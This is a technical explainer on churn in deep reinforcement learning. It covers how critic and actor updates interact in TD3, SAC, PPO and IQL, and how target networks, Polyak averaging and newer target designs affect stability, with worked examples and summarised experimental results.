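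$$d^{Q}_{\nabla_a}(\bar s) = \nabla_a Q_{\theta'}(\bar s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\theta}(\bar s,a) = \nabla_a c_Q(\bar s,a) \quad\text{at } a = \pi(\bar s).$$

If the slope in B was 1.0, it is now 1.5, a deviation of 0.5. In C the deviation is zero, because all actions gained the same amount.

Next, the actor trains on B. Its weights $\phi$ also determine its actions in other states, where the policy churn is, to first order,

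$$c_\pi(\bar s) = \pi_{\phi'}(\bar s) - \pi_\phi(\bar s) \approx \alpha_\pi\, k_\phi(\bar s, s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)},$$

where $\alpha_\pi$ is the actor's learning rate and $k_\phi$ is its neural tangent kernel. Let the learning rate be 0.1, and let the kernel be 1 at B itself and 0.8 between B and C. The action in B rises by 0.15, and the action in C rises by 0.12, to 0.42. With the old slope, the two changes would have been 0.10 and 0.08.

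The new action in C has a different value. If an update changes the actor's action in a state from $a_{\text{old}}$ to $a_{\text{new}}$, the policy-value deviation is the part of the change in value that comes from the new action:

$$d^{\pi}_{Q}(\bar s) = Q(\bar s,a_{\text{new}}) - Q(\bar s,a_{\text{old}}) \approx \nabla_a Q(\bar s,a_{\text{old}})^\top c_\pi(\bar s).$$

With a slope of 2 in C, this is $2 \times 0.12 = 0.24$, and the changed slope in B accounts for a third of it.

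The critic now values the actor's action in C at $10 + 0.1 + 0.24 = 10.34$. When the transition from A comes up for training, its target is 11.24 instead of 10.9, and its TD error is 0.84 instead of 0.5. An update on this transition is therefore 67% larger, and so is the churn it causes elsewhere, which starts the next pass. For any transition from $s$ to $s'$, the shift in the TD error is

$$\Delta\delta = \gamma\big(c_Q(s',\pi_\phi(s')) + d^{\pi}_{Q}(s')\big) - c_Q(s,a).$$

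Tang and Berseth's full derivation has more terms, because the earlier update also changes the critic's gradient at $(s,a)$, so the same TD error then moves the weights in a slightly different direction.

Under these formulas, a pass can either enlarge or shrink the next update. If the value churn in B and C had the opposite sign, the slope in B would be 0.5, the action in C would rise by 0.04, and the TD error at A would end at 0.48, slightly below where it started.

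Tang and Berseth call these shifts biases, but they measure them against hypothetical networks whose outputs change only on the states in the batch, so a shift may be an improvement. For example, if the true value of the actor's new action in C is 10.34, the pass has corrected the target for A.

The size of the value churn is also a poor guide to how much it disturbs the actor. If all the values in a state rise by 2, the critic's slope with respect to the action stays the same. But adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(100a)$ changes no value by more than 0.01 and can change the slope by as much as 1. Fujimoto and colleagues addressed a related problem, in which a deterministic actor overfits to narrow peaks in the critic. Their algorithm, TD3, adds a little random noise to the next action when it computes a target, which trains the critic to give similar actions similar values. Without this noise,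 TD3's average return fell from 3,305 to 2,393 in Hopper, but only from 4,185 to 4,155 in Ant.

The shape of the critic can also limit how far the actor moves. If the critic's value in a state peaks at some action, the slope shrinks as the actor approaches that action and changes sign if the actor overshoots. A changed slope then moves the actor to a somewhat different action but doesn't push it in the same direction indefinitely.

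### The double bias in TD3 and SAC

TD3 and SAC use the value of the actor's own action, $Q(s,\pi(s))$, as the next-state part of the critic's target and as the quantity the actor learns to increase. Churn in either network changes this value, which Tang and Berseth call a dual bias. In the example, the value in C rises by 0.10 because the critic changed and by 0.24 because the actor did. The two contributions can also cancel, as they would if the critic's churn in C were −0.24.

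How quickly the bias reaches the targets depends on which networks have delayed copies. If the copies matched the current networks before the pass and then moved 0.5% of the way towards the updated networks, the target for A would rise by only about 0.002 in TD3, which delays both the actor and the critics. In SAC, which uses delayed critics but the current actor, the target would rise by about 0.24 straight away. Policy churn in SAC can also change the entropy bonus in the target by changing how spread out the actions are in untrained states.

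TD3's two critics give some protection against upward shifts in value. The actor follows the gradient of only one critic, but the target uses the lower of the two predictions, so the target doesn't change if churn raises only the higher one. This doesn't protect against downward shifts, because a drop in the lower prediction also lowers the target.

### How PPO leaves its clipping range

PPO's critic predicts the value of a state without taking an action as input, so it gives the actor no gradient with respect to the action. It affects the actor only through estimates of whether each recorded action did better than average. Churn can cause a different problem in PPO by undermining the limit on how much each update changes the policy.

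That limit concerns the probability ratio, the new probability of a recorded action divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. PPO removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond $1 \pm \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ often 0.1 or 0.2. Suppose that training has moved the actor's weights from $\phi_{\text{old}}$ to $\phi$, and an update on other states then moves them to $\phi'$. For an action $\bar a$ in a state $\bar s$ outside the latest batch, the ratio is a product:

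$$\frac{\pi_{\phi'}(\bar a\mid\bar s)}{\pi_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(\bar a\mid\bar s)} = \frac{\pi_{\phi}(\bar a\mid\bar s)}{\pi_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(\bar a\mid\bar s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\phi'}(\bar a\mid\bar s)}{\pi_{\phi}(\bar a\mid\bar s)}.$$

The last factor is policy churn, which the clipped objective for the current batch does not limit. If a state's ratio is 1.08 after its own update, and ten updates on other states each multiply it by 1.01, it reaches 1.19, above the limit of 1.1. For an action that did better than average, clipping then sets the gradient to zero, which doesn't bring the ratio back down.

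Critic and actor changes have many opportunities to feed into each other. In Tang and Berseth's experiments, PPO collects 2,048 steps and passes over them ten times, splitting each pass into 32 mini-batches, which makes 320 updates. Each state is in the mini-batch for ten of these updates and outside it for the other 310.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, work through an extreme case in which only one neuron in the actor's last hidden layer is still active. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 in state X and 2 in state Y, and two actions start with equal probability in both states. The first action did better than average in both, so training raises its probability towards the clipping limit, which is 0.6 when $\epsilon = 0.2$. The probability reaches 0.6 first in Y, and updates from Y stop. Updates from X continue until the probability there is also 0.6, and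 because both states depend on the same neuron, these updates raise the probability in Y to 0.69. This is 1.38 times its starting value, above the limit of 1.2. If the neuron's output had opposite signs in the two states, updates from each state would lower the action's probability in the other.

Moalla and colleagues also trained PPO on six Atari games and four robot-control tasks, with five seeds per setting. They tracked the rank of the actor's features, roughly the number of independent patterns in its last hidden layer across states. Ratios strayed furthest from the limits around the point where the rank collapsed. They found no significant correlation between rank and the size of the violations while the rank was high. Their data don't separate violations caused by updates on other states from those caused by a state's own last step overshooting the limit, so the toy case is the main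 evidence for the mechanism.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) found that PPO's clipping restrains the policy and benefits learning, even though it does not strictly keep the probability ratio within the clipping range.

A critic can affect the actor more directly if the two networks share their hidden layers. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, which give frequent rewards, sharing reduced the violations and improved the worst runs. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's features collapsed, and sharing them ruined the actor's performance. When Moalla and colleagues hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. This is good evidence that a failing critic can damage an actor through shared weights. The standard TD3 and SAC agents keep the two networks separate, so their critics can't affect the actor this way.

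### Churn that raises the critic's values

Tang and Berseth report less value and policy churn in TD3 and SAC than in Double DQN. They credit the separation of actor and critic, and suggest that the robot-control tasks may also have smoother dynamics than the MinAtar games they used for Double DQN. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the training setups differed in other ways. TD3 and SAC trained on batches of 256 instead of 32, and updated their target networks by Polyak averaging instead of periodic copying. Tang and Berseth also measured policy churn as a distance between actions or distributions for TD3 and SAC, but as the share of greedy actions that changed for Double DQN.

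Signed value churn in TD3 and SAC fluctuated around zero, so the critics' value estimates showed no general tendency to rise or fall. However, spans of up to 50 updates are too short to reveal a slow trend.

The policy-value deviation, in contrast, was positive on average, meaning that the current critic assigned higher values to the current actor's actions than to an earlier actor's. This was true even though Tang and Berseth drew the states separately from the training batches.

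The formulas explain how this can happen. Combining the expressions for policy churn and policy-value deviation gives, for a single action dimension,

$$d^{\pi}_{Q}(\bar s) \approx \alpha_\pi\, k_\phi(\bar s,s)\,\nabla_a Q(\bar s,\pi(\bar s))\,\nabla_a Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

This is positive if the kernel is positive and the value rises in the same direction in both states. For example, if a higher torque is better in both B and C, training on B improves the action in C. If the slope in C were −2, the same update would lower the value there by 0.24. A positive average therefore suggests that policy churn contains useful generalisation. Suppressing all policy churn would discard some of what the actor learns about states outside the batch.

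However, the actor was trained to maximize the scores of the same critic that evaluates these actions. Tang and Berseth acknowledge that the improvement could be "delusional", because churn changes the critic as well. An earlier argument by Fujimoto and colleagues shows how. They compare two small actor updates of equal size, one that follows the slope of the learned critic and one that follows the slope of the true values. The learned critic rates the first actor at least as highly as the second, although the first actor's true value is no higher than the second's. A positive score from the critic is therefore expected even if the critic is wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces that action.

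Some of the positive average may also come from direct training, because the reference states stayed in the replay buffer and the actor may have trained on some of them. Running both actions in the simulator from held-out states would show how much of the gain is real.

### Does the cycle amplify churn?

Churn accumulates if each update adds a change of similar size, and it amplifies if the changes from one update make later changes larger. Tang and Berseth derive the terms through which a change can feed back, but they do not prove that the changes grow. They leave an analysis under concrete assumptions to future work.

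Their measurements do not show amplification either. Churn in TD3 and SAC levelled off within 50 updates, and its continued growth in Double DQN could be just a random walk. These curves are averages over all of training, so they cannot show whether the churn from a single update grows as training continues. A more direct test would be to copy an agent halfway through training, change the copy's critic slightly, and train both agents on the same batches. If the cycle amplifies churn, the two critics' predictions should diverge faster when the actors are learning than when the actors are frozen.

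The closest existing test of this cycle is Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment in Hopper, where removing the target networks made the value estimates diverge wildly only if the policy was learning. This is good evidence that the cycle can amplify errors when target networks don't slow it down. But the experiment does not isolate churn, because an actor that learns to choose overestimated actions would raise the targets even if every update changed the networks' outputs only for the states in its batch.

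TD3's other safeguards give mixed evidence. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, to let the critic's errors shrink before the actor uses them. Fujimoto and colleagues removed this delay and kept the rest of TD3:

| Task | Return with the delay | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,591 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 2,407 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 4,695 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 3,754 |

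Delaying the actor's updates clearly helped in Hopper, seems to have helped in Ant, and made little difference in the other two tasks. TD3 updates its target networks on the same schedule as the actor, so the experiment also changed how often the targets were updated.

A standard result in control theory, the small-gain theorem, is that a feedback loop like this one is stable if the product of its two gains is below 1. Here, the gains are the actor error produced by each unit of critic error and the critic error produced by each unit of actor error. If they are 0.5 and 0.8, a critic error of 1 comes back as 0.4, then 0.16, and the total approaches 1.67. If the first gain were 1.5 instead, each round would multiply the error by 1.2, making it about six times larger after ten rounds.

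Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, applied a version of this theorem to an agent that makes one critic update for every actor update. Earlier proofs mostly slowed the actor down or gave the critic many updates in between, so that the critic was always nearly correct. Here both networks learn at rates proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of updates. Over the second half of training, the average squared error of the critic's weights and the average squared policy gradient are both at most of order

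$$\delta_{\text{fit}}^2 + \frac{1}{\mu\sqrt{t}}.$$

$\delta_{\text{fit}}$ measures how far the best available critic is from the true values, and $\mu$ measures how strongly TD learning pulls the critic towards that best fit. If the critic can represent the values exactly, the critic's error and the policy gradient both approach zero. The gradient measures how much a small change could still improve the policy, so the actor and critic errors shrink together even though each depends on the other.

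The difficult part of the proof is that an actor whose true gradient is almost zero can still take large steps if the critic is wrong, and those steps change what the critic has to learn. The proof therefore needs a nonlinear form of the theorem, and the ratio between the actor's and critic's learning rates has to suit the problem.

This result shows that actor-critic cycles do not always amplify errors. It is only weak evidence about whether TD3 or SAC does so in practice, because it assumes a linear critic with fixed features, enough exploration, and independent samples from the current policy. Deep agents train on old data, and their features change with every update. Olshevsky and Gharesifard also note that their critic's update could diverge even for a fixed policy if its samples came from a different distribution.

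### IQL, a critic that never uses the actor

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) allows a comparison with half of the cycle missing. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it for fixed datasets, where the values of untried actions are unreliable. It trains a $Q$ and a $V$ together. The target for $Q$ is

$$y = r + \gamma V(s'),$$

which contains no action from the actor. $V$ learns from the $Q$ values of the actions in the dataset, with a loss that penalises predictions that are too low more heavily than predictions that are too high. This pulls $V$ towards the value of the best recorded actions. The actor learns to imitate the dataset, giving each action a weight of $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the better ones.

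Value churn still changes these weights and so affects the actor, but changes in the actor cannot affect the critic. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that one can therefore train the actor alongside the critic or after it.

Tang and Berseth tried the second option. They trained the critic for a million steps, froze it, and then trained the actor for a million steps. The usual version trains both together for the same number of steps. The tasks come from AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze:

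| AntMaze task | Trained together | Actor trained on the final critic |
|---|---|---|
| umaze | 77.0 ± 5.5 | 60.0 ± 3.9 |
| umaze-diverse | 54.3 ± 5.5 | 55.0 ± 5.5 |
| medium-play | 65.8 ± 11.7 | 52.5 ± 3.4 |
| medium-diverse | 73.8 ± 5.5 | 53.3 ± 5.9 |
| large-play | 42.0 ± 4.5 | 17.5 ± 4.1 |
| large-diverse | 30.3 ± 3.6 | 5.8 ± 2.2 |

Training the actor on the final critic, rather than training the two jointly, lowered scores on five of the six tasks and reduced the average from 57.2 to 40.7. The gap on medium-play is about as large as its uncertainty, but the drops in the large mazes are much larger than theirs. The joint-training scores come from a public benchmark, so other differences between the two sets of runs may account for some of the gap.

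Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found an effect in the same direction on simulated walking and running tasks. Training IQL's actor on a fixed critic lowered the total return by 16.3%. However, they used only three seeds, and IQL was sensitive to many such choices. Leaving out reward normalisation lowered the return by 17.2%, and changing the actor's learning rate lowered it by 14.4%.

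The chain effect does not explain these losses. IQL's critic learns the same way whether or not an actor is training beside it, so joint training cannot have improved its values. The difference must arise in the actor, which did better with a critic that was still changing than with a frozen one. If value churn only harmed the actor, freezing the critic should have helped.

Tang and Berseth say the result is hard to explain, but guess that the final critic contains the churn of all its earlier updates. Another possibility is that an actor trained alongside the critic learns from thousands of slightly different critics, so their individual errors partly average out. Training an actor on randomly chosen saved critics would test this. If it recovered most of the lost score, the variety of critics would matter, not the order in which the actor meets them.

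Penalising churn in either the actor or the critic raised IQL's scores on most of the AntMaze tasks, although IQL lacks the chain effect's cycle between the two networks. Better scores after a churn penalty in TD3 or SAC are therefore not enough to show that the penalty worked by interrupting that cycle.

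## Slowing the targets with target networks and Polyak averaging

A target network acts on the cycle between critic and actor only at the bootstrapped target. Churn in the critic does not affect later targets until it reaches the target network's weights, and two rules control how quickly that happens.

The rule in DQN is a hard update, which copies the critic every $C$ updates and leaves the target network unchanged in between:

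$$\theta^- \leftarrow \theta \quad \text{once every } C \text{ updates.}$$

Polyak averaging, the rule in DDPG, TD3 and SAC, moves the target network slightly at every step:

$$\theta^- \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta^- + \tau\,\theta.$$

DQN's target for a stored transition stays constant until the critic's weights are next copied to the target network. Double DQN's target can change sooner, because the current critic selects the next action and the target network only evaluates it. If churn changes the greedy action in the next state, the target changes immediately.

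Neither target networks nor Polyak averaging stops the critic's own predictions from changing. In the first-order formula for churn, a target network affects only the TD error. In Double DQN on Atari, greedy actions keep changing at every update, even though the target network stays fixed for 7,500 updates at a time.

### Jitter and drift

Three calculations show how a Polyak target follows a single prediction when $\tau = 0.005$ and the critic is linear in its weights.

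Suppose the prediction jumps to a new value and stays there. Each update leaves a fraction $1-\tau$ of the gap between target and critic, so the gap halves after

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\tau)} \approx 138 \text{ updates.}$$

If the prediction instead rises by $v$ at every update, the gap widens until the target rises just as fast. The gap levels off at $v(1-\tau)/\tau = 199v$, which puts the target about 200 updates behind the prediction.

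If the critic's prediction varies around a fixed mean with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the target's variance $s^2$ settles where $s^2 = (1-\tau)^2 s^2 + \tau^2\sigma^2$, so $s^2 = \sigma^2\,\tau/(2-\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.005$, the target's standard deviation is about 5% of the critic's.

A hard copy has no such filter. It takes over whatever noise the critic had at that moment and keeps it until the next copy. A copy every 400 updates has about the same average delay as $\tau = 0.005$, but it treats noise and drift differently:

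| Critic's prediction | Polyak target, $\tau = 0.005$ | Copy every 400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 10.0 and 10.2 | Stays within 0.0003 of 10.1 | Keeps the value it had at the last copy |
| Rises by 0.001 at every update | Rises by 0.001 at every update, 0.2 behind | Jumps by 0.4 at each copy |
| Takes random steps of typical size 0.2 | Moves by about 0.01 per update, typically 2 away from the critic | Jumps by about 4 at each copy |

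In the last row, Polyak averaging makes the target's individual steps 20 times smaller than the critic's. But over many thousands of updates, the target moves as far as the critic does. The critic's random steps accumulate instead of varying around a fixed value, so averaging smooths out short-term jitter but not persistent drift.

Averaging a neural network's weights is not the same as averaging its predictions. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another, the weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give a prediction of 3 for an input of 1, but their average, (2, 2), gives 4. Successive critics are usually close enough together for the linear figures to hold roughly. The figures become less reliable if the critic changes a lot within the few hundred updates that the average covers.

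### Slower divergence in the A-to-B example

In the runaway example from earlier, the critic trained only on state A, with features (1, 0), and took its targets from state B, with features (1.2, 0). Only one weight $w$ matters there. If all rewards are zero, the correct weight is zero, and an update with a target weight $w^-$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.188\,w^- - w).$$

Without a target network, $w^-$ equals $w$ and the error grows at every update. With a frozen target, $w$ rises to $1.188\,w^-$ and stops. When $w$ is next copied to $w^-$, the process repeats from this new value.

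| Targets | Growth of the error per 100 updates | Updates until the error is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| No target network | 6.4-fold | about 120 |
| Copy every 100 updates | 1.19-fold | about 1,300 |
| Polyak averaging, $\tau = 0.005$ | 1.09-fold | about 2,600 |

(The Polyak figures leave out a brief adjustment at the start.)

Slower targets delay the divergence but don't stop it. Lengthening the copy interval reduces the growth per update, but each copy still increases the error by 19%. With Double DQN's 7,500-update interval, ten million updates include 1,333 copies, and the error would grow by a factor of nearly $10^{100}$.

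A target network can also make a convergent critic diverge. Let B have the features (−1.2, 0) instead, so that raising A's value lowers B's. Without a target network, the error shrinks by 22% per update. With a copy every 100 updates, the critic fits each frozen target completely, and each copy multiplies the error by −1.19, so the values alternate in sign and slowly grow. Copying every 23 updates or fewer prevents this because each copy comes before the critic has moved far enough for the error to grow. Polyak averaging at $\tau = 0.005$ also converges, since the target network starts to follow as soon as the critic's values change direction.

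In other cases, a critic diverges without a target network and converges with one. Suppose a critic has two weights, and a complete fit to frozen targets would set them to

$$w_1 = 1.5\,w_1^- - 2\,w_2^-, \qquad w_2 = w_1^- - w_2^-.$$

On its own, the first weight would grow by half with every fit, but the second weight pulls it back. Suppose each update moves the first weight 10% of the way to its fitted value, but the second only 1%. If the targets change with every update, the second weight corrects the first too late, and the errors oscillate with an amplitude that grows by about 1.5% per update. If the weights are instead copied to the target network every 500 updates, both have time to reach their fitted values before the targets change, and the error halves about every two copies.

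### When a target network makes learning converge

Whether slower targets help therefore depends on what would happen if the critic fully fitted each set of frozen targets. The theory of target networks makes this dependence precise, but each result covers only part of what a deep agent does.

In the easiest setting, a linear critic evaluates a fixed policy on independent samples of that policy's experience, and ordinary TD learning already converges. Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that TD learning with an averaged target also converges, to the same weights as ordinary TD, provided that the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. For targets copied periodically from the critic, they bounded the error after a finite number of samples. If the critic fit each target exactly, each copy would multiply the error by at most $\gamma$, so halving the error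 would take up to 69 copies at $\gamma = 0.99$.

In their small simulations, the averaged target slowed learning at first but later gave smaller errors with less variance. Periodic copying sometimes produced unstable fluctuations until they lowered the learning rate with each copy.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, allow off-policy data and nonlinear critics, but they also keep the policy fixed. They treat all the updates between two copies as a single update of the target network. Apart from sampling noise, the error then changes from one copy to the next by a factor of at most

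$$q^{C-1} J_{\text{TD}} + \big(1+q^{C-1}\big) J_{\text{fit}}.$$

$J_{\text{TD}}$ bounds how much one ordinary TD update can multiply the error, and $J_{\text{fit}}$ does the same for a complete fit to frozen targets. $q$ is the fraction of the fitting error that remains after one update in the direction where the critic learns most slowly. As the interval $C$ grows, $q^{C-1}$ vanishes and only $J_{\text{fit}}$ remains. If $J_{\text{fit}}$ is below 1, a long enough interval guarantees convergence to within a small distance of the solution, even where ordinary TD learning diverges.

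For example, let $J_{\text{TD}} = 1.5$ and $J_{\text{fit}} = 0.85$. The bound falls below 1 at an interval of 28 updates if each update removes 10% of the slowest fitting error, and at 275 updates if each removes 1%. In the A-to-B example with B = (1.2, 0), a complete fit multiplies the error by 1.188, so no interval is long enough.

Fellows and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a small problem where off-policy TD learning diverges even though a linear critic can represent the correct values. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the weights diverged when the target network copied them every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged when it copied them every 500 or more updates.

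The benefit disappears if the learning rate decays to zero while the interval between copies stays the same, because the critic then hardly moves between copies and a frozen target is almost the same as a current one. Fellows and colleagues conclude that target networks help only with learning rates that stay above zero, as deep agents' normally do. Their guarantee also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction throughout the region where the weights move, as it does near a well-defined minimum. They prove that a regulariser chosen to suit the problem can always bring $J_{\text{fit}}$ below 1 without moving the solution.

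Q-learning adds a difficulty because the greedy actions change as the critic learns. Lee (2026) analyzes this problem for linear critics with averaged, noise-free updates in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*. Each choice of greedy actions gives a different linear update. Lee calculates the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these updates could produce. If it is below 1, the critic converges from any starting point.

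If this guarantee holds for complete fits, it also holds for every sufficiently long copy interval and every sufficiently small $\tau$ above zero. If it holds for ordinary Q-learning, it also holds at an interval of one update and for $\tau$ close to 1, provided the target network averages in the critic's updated weights. Neither case settles what happens in between, because an intermediate interval can fail when both extremes work, or work when both fail. A value above 1 doesn't prove divergence, since the agent may never go through the worst sequence of greedy actions.

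These theorems do not specify how long is long enough, and they assume that every state-action pair appears in the data. The A-to-B example violates that assumption because state B never appears, but its growth factors follow from the same formulas. None of the three analyses covers TD3 and SAC, which combine a nonlinear critic, old data and an actor that keeps learning.

When learning converges, the target network and the critic have the same weights, so the critic's fixed points are the same as without a target network. Slow targets therefore don't correct errors that come from missing data. A nonlinear critic may have several fixed points, and a target network could affect which one it reaches.

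Slow targets can delay learning, most clearly in a table whose entries are all updated together, where ordinary learning converges without a target network. Lee gives the worst-case factor by which each copy multiplies the error as $\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\alpha_{\text{lr}})^C$, where $C$ is the number of updates between copies. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a learning rate of 0.1, 100 ordinary updates shrink the error by at least 9.5%, while copying every 100 updates guarantees only a 1% reduction over the same period.

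### A test of slower learning

A lower learning rate makes each weight change smaller, and slower targets limit how quickly churn feeds back into training. Either might therefore do the job of a separate method against churn. Tang and Berseth checked this by varying both settings in TD3 and Double DQN. The defaults were a learning rate of 0.0003 for both agents, $\tau = 0.005$ for TD3, and a copy every 1,000 steps for Double DQN. The figures are mean final returns over six seeds:

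| Setting | TD3, Walker2d | TD3, Ant | Double DQN, Asterix | Double DQN, Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4,059 | 3,069 | 15.05 | 49.21 |
| Learning rate ÷ 2 | 2,775 | 2,409 | 19.26 | 55.83 |
| Learning rate ÷ 10 | 1,314 | 1,024 | 16.20 | 49.20 |
| Target update rate ÷ 5 | 3,170 | 3,375 | 11.36 | 50.76 |
| Target update rate × 5 | 4,057 | 2,743 | 18.26 | 54.33 |

Tang and Berseth conclude that slowing down cannot solve churn, and that churn needs separate treatment. The TD3 results with lower learning rates fit this view. Halving the rate reduced the return by 32% on Walker2d and 22% on Ant, and dividing it by ten reduced the return by about two thirds on both.

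The Double DQN results don't fit it. Halving the learning rate raised the return by 28% on Asterix and 13% on Freeway, and a tenth of the default rate did no worse than the default. The default was probably too high, at least for this agent, and a better learning rate might provide some of the same benefit as a churn penalty.

Changing the target rate had no consistent effect. Slower targets helped TD3 on Ant but hurt it on Walker2d, while faster targets improved Double DQN's performance on both games. The results have no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

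The experiment also measured only returns, so it does not show how much churn each setting removed. A low learning rate reduces churn but also slows learning, so an agent can score badly after a fixed number of steps just because it has not finished learning. Longer runs, with churn measured at equal returns, would separate the effect of lower churn from that of slower learning.

### Newer target designs

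Several recent designs keep a second network but change what it learns or how the agent uses it.

In *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, Lee, Park and Lee (2025) train the target network instead of copying the critic's weights into it. In the simpler of their two versions, the target network learns by gradient descent to match the critic's predictions on each mini-batch. In the second version, each network learns from bootstrapped targets computed with the other, and a penalty discourages differences between their predictions. They prove that both versions converge to the optimal values in the tabular case.

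On Cartpole, a DQN with a well-chosen copy interval learned slightly faster than either new version. On Acrobot, all the methods performed about equally, and on Pendulum the new versions did better. The new versions were a little less sensitive to their settings than DQN was to its copy interval, but their performance often collapsed after a fast start. Lee and colleagues accept that the results don't establish an advantage. In a deep network, the method also adds a source of churn, because training the target network on one mini-batch changes its predictions for every other state.

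Target-aligned learning leaves the target network as it is and changes which transitions the critic trains on. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, calculate two TD errors for each transition: $\bar\delta$ with the target network's target, and $\delta$ with a target from the current critic. If both have the same sign and $\bar\delta$ is no larger in size than $\delta$, the transition gets the top score of 1. Otherwise its score is

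$$\frac{|\delta|}{|\delta| + |\delta - \bar\delta|},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\delta = 1$, a $\bar\delta$ of 0.5 scores 1, a $\bar\delta$ of 2 scores 0.5, and a $\bar\delta$ of −0.5 scores 0.4. The agent draws more transitions than it needs and trains on those with the highest scores.

The reasoning is that the critic would soon have to undo the other updates. In 97.8% of snapshots of DQN agents on four MinAtar games, the current critic's weights were closer to the next target network's than the old target network's were. This is less surprising given that the next target network is a copy of the same critic a little later. On ten Atari games, the method raised the median peak score by 38% and took less than 4% more time. A peak score measures only the best point in a run, so training could still have been unstable. Pleiss and colleagues also point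 out that their reasoning treats each transition separately, whereas in a deep network an update on one transition changes the estimates for others.

Merged targets are target networks built from several past critics. *Memory Merge DQN* (Ly, Dazeley and colleagues, 2026) keeps the most recent copies of the critic and averages them weight by weight. A copy's value for a weight counts more if small changes to it would strongly affect that copy's $Q$-values on sampled states. The newest copy also gets some extra influence. If a weight is 1.0 in an older copy with sensitivity 3, and 2.0 in the newest copy with sensitivity 1, the merged weight is 1.25 before the extra influence, compared with 1.5 for a plain average.

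An earlier method, Averaged DQN, averages the predictions of past networks rather than their weights, so it avoids the problem of (1, 3) and (3, 1) averaging to (2, 2), which differs from both. However, it has to evaluate every stored network to compute a target, whereas a merged target requires evaluating only one. Ly and colleagues add layer normalisation to keep the merged copies compatible.

They trained agents on Atari games for ten million steps with four seeds, and Memory Merge came first in more games than any of the four alternatives. In their summary, they report that it beat DQN, Averaged DQN and a target-free agent called PQN. The plain DQN lacked the layer normalisation and newer activation function of the other agents, so that comparison is weak evidence about merging. The DQN with layer normalisation is a more informative comparison, but they don't claim an overall win over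 it in the summary.

All three designs are meant to improve the targets. Any reduction in the critic's own churn would be a side effect, and higher scores are not evidence that it happened.

### Critics without a target network

A target network is not essential. Some agents learn well with targets from the current critic and control the size of updates, or how far updates spread, by other means.

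PQN also does without a replay buffer. According to Ly and colleagues, it collects fresh data from many parallel copies of the environment and stabilises the critic with layer normalisation and regularisation. CrossQ, a variant of SAC, uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and spread across the mini-batch. CrossQ passes the current and next state-action pairs through the critic together, so both sets of predictions use the same statistics.

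Streaming agents discard each transition after a single update. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stream-X family, which has no replay buffer, mini-batches or target network. These agents normalise observations, rewards and the activations of every layer, and their optimiser estimates how large a step can be before it overshoots. To build a baseline, Nilaksh and colleagues replaced this optimiser with ordinary gradient descent and put a target network back in.

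The A-to-B example suggests why normalisation can replace slow targets. The error diverged because B's feature vector was longer than A's. If normalisation gives both vectors a length of 1, B becomes (1, 0), the same as A. An update that raises A's value by 0.1 then raises its target by 0.099, so the error shrinks by 0.1% per update. The error on a single transition can't diverge for any other direction of B either, because the kernel between the normalised vectors is at most 1.

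That argument covers one transition and one layer. With several transitions, combinations of errors can still amplify each other, and in a deep network the kernel also includes the gradients of earlier layers. Yue and colleagues provide better evidence from offline learning, where they measured the kernel of a whole network and found that layer normalisation made it decrease with the distance between inputs.

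Another way to remove the target network is to change the target formula. Lee and colleagues cite DeepMellow, which replaces the maximum over next actions with a smooth approximation that is less prone to overestimation. They also describe a form of functional regularisation that penalises departures from an earlier copy of the critic.

A good score without a target network shows that an agent can learn from fast-moving targets. It doesn't show that its predictions are steady.

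### Choosing a copy interval or τ

Periodic copying and Polyak averaging have similar average delays when $C \approx 2/\tau$. A $\tau$ of 0.005 corresponds to a copy every 400 updates, and a copy every 1,000 updates corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.002. These counts are in critic updates and assume that Polyak averaging runs after each one. TD3 runs it after every second critic update, which doubles the half-life at $\tau = 0.005$ to about 277 critic updates.

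The length of the task limits how slowly the targets can change. If values are stored in a table and targets are one-step, each copy to the target extends a reward's effect back by one state, so a reward 100 steps away needs about 100 copies to affect the first state. That takes 100,000 updates if the target is copied every 1,000 updates, and 750,000 at Double DQN's interval of 7,500. Generalisation between states can shorten the delay, as can targets that include several observed rewards.

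The interval between target copies also needs to be long enough for the critic to fit the frozen target, and how long that takes depends on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate cuts the critic's progress between copies by about half, so the interval may need to double. If a critic diverges, Fellows and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate and lengthening the interval until training is stable, then keeping the interval as short as stability allows.

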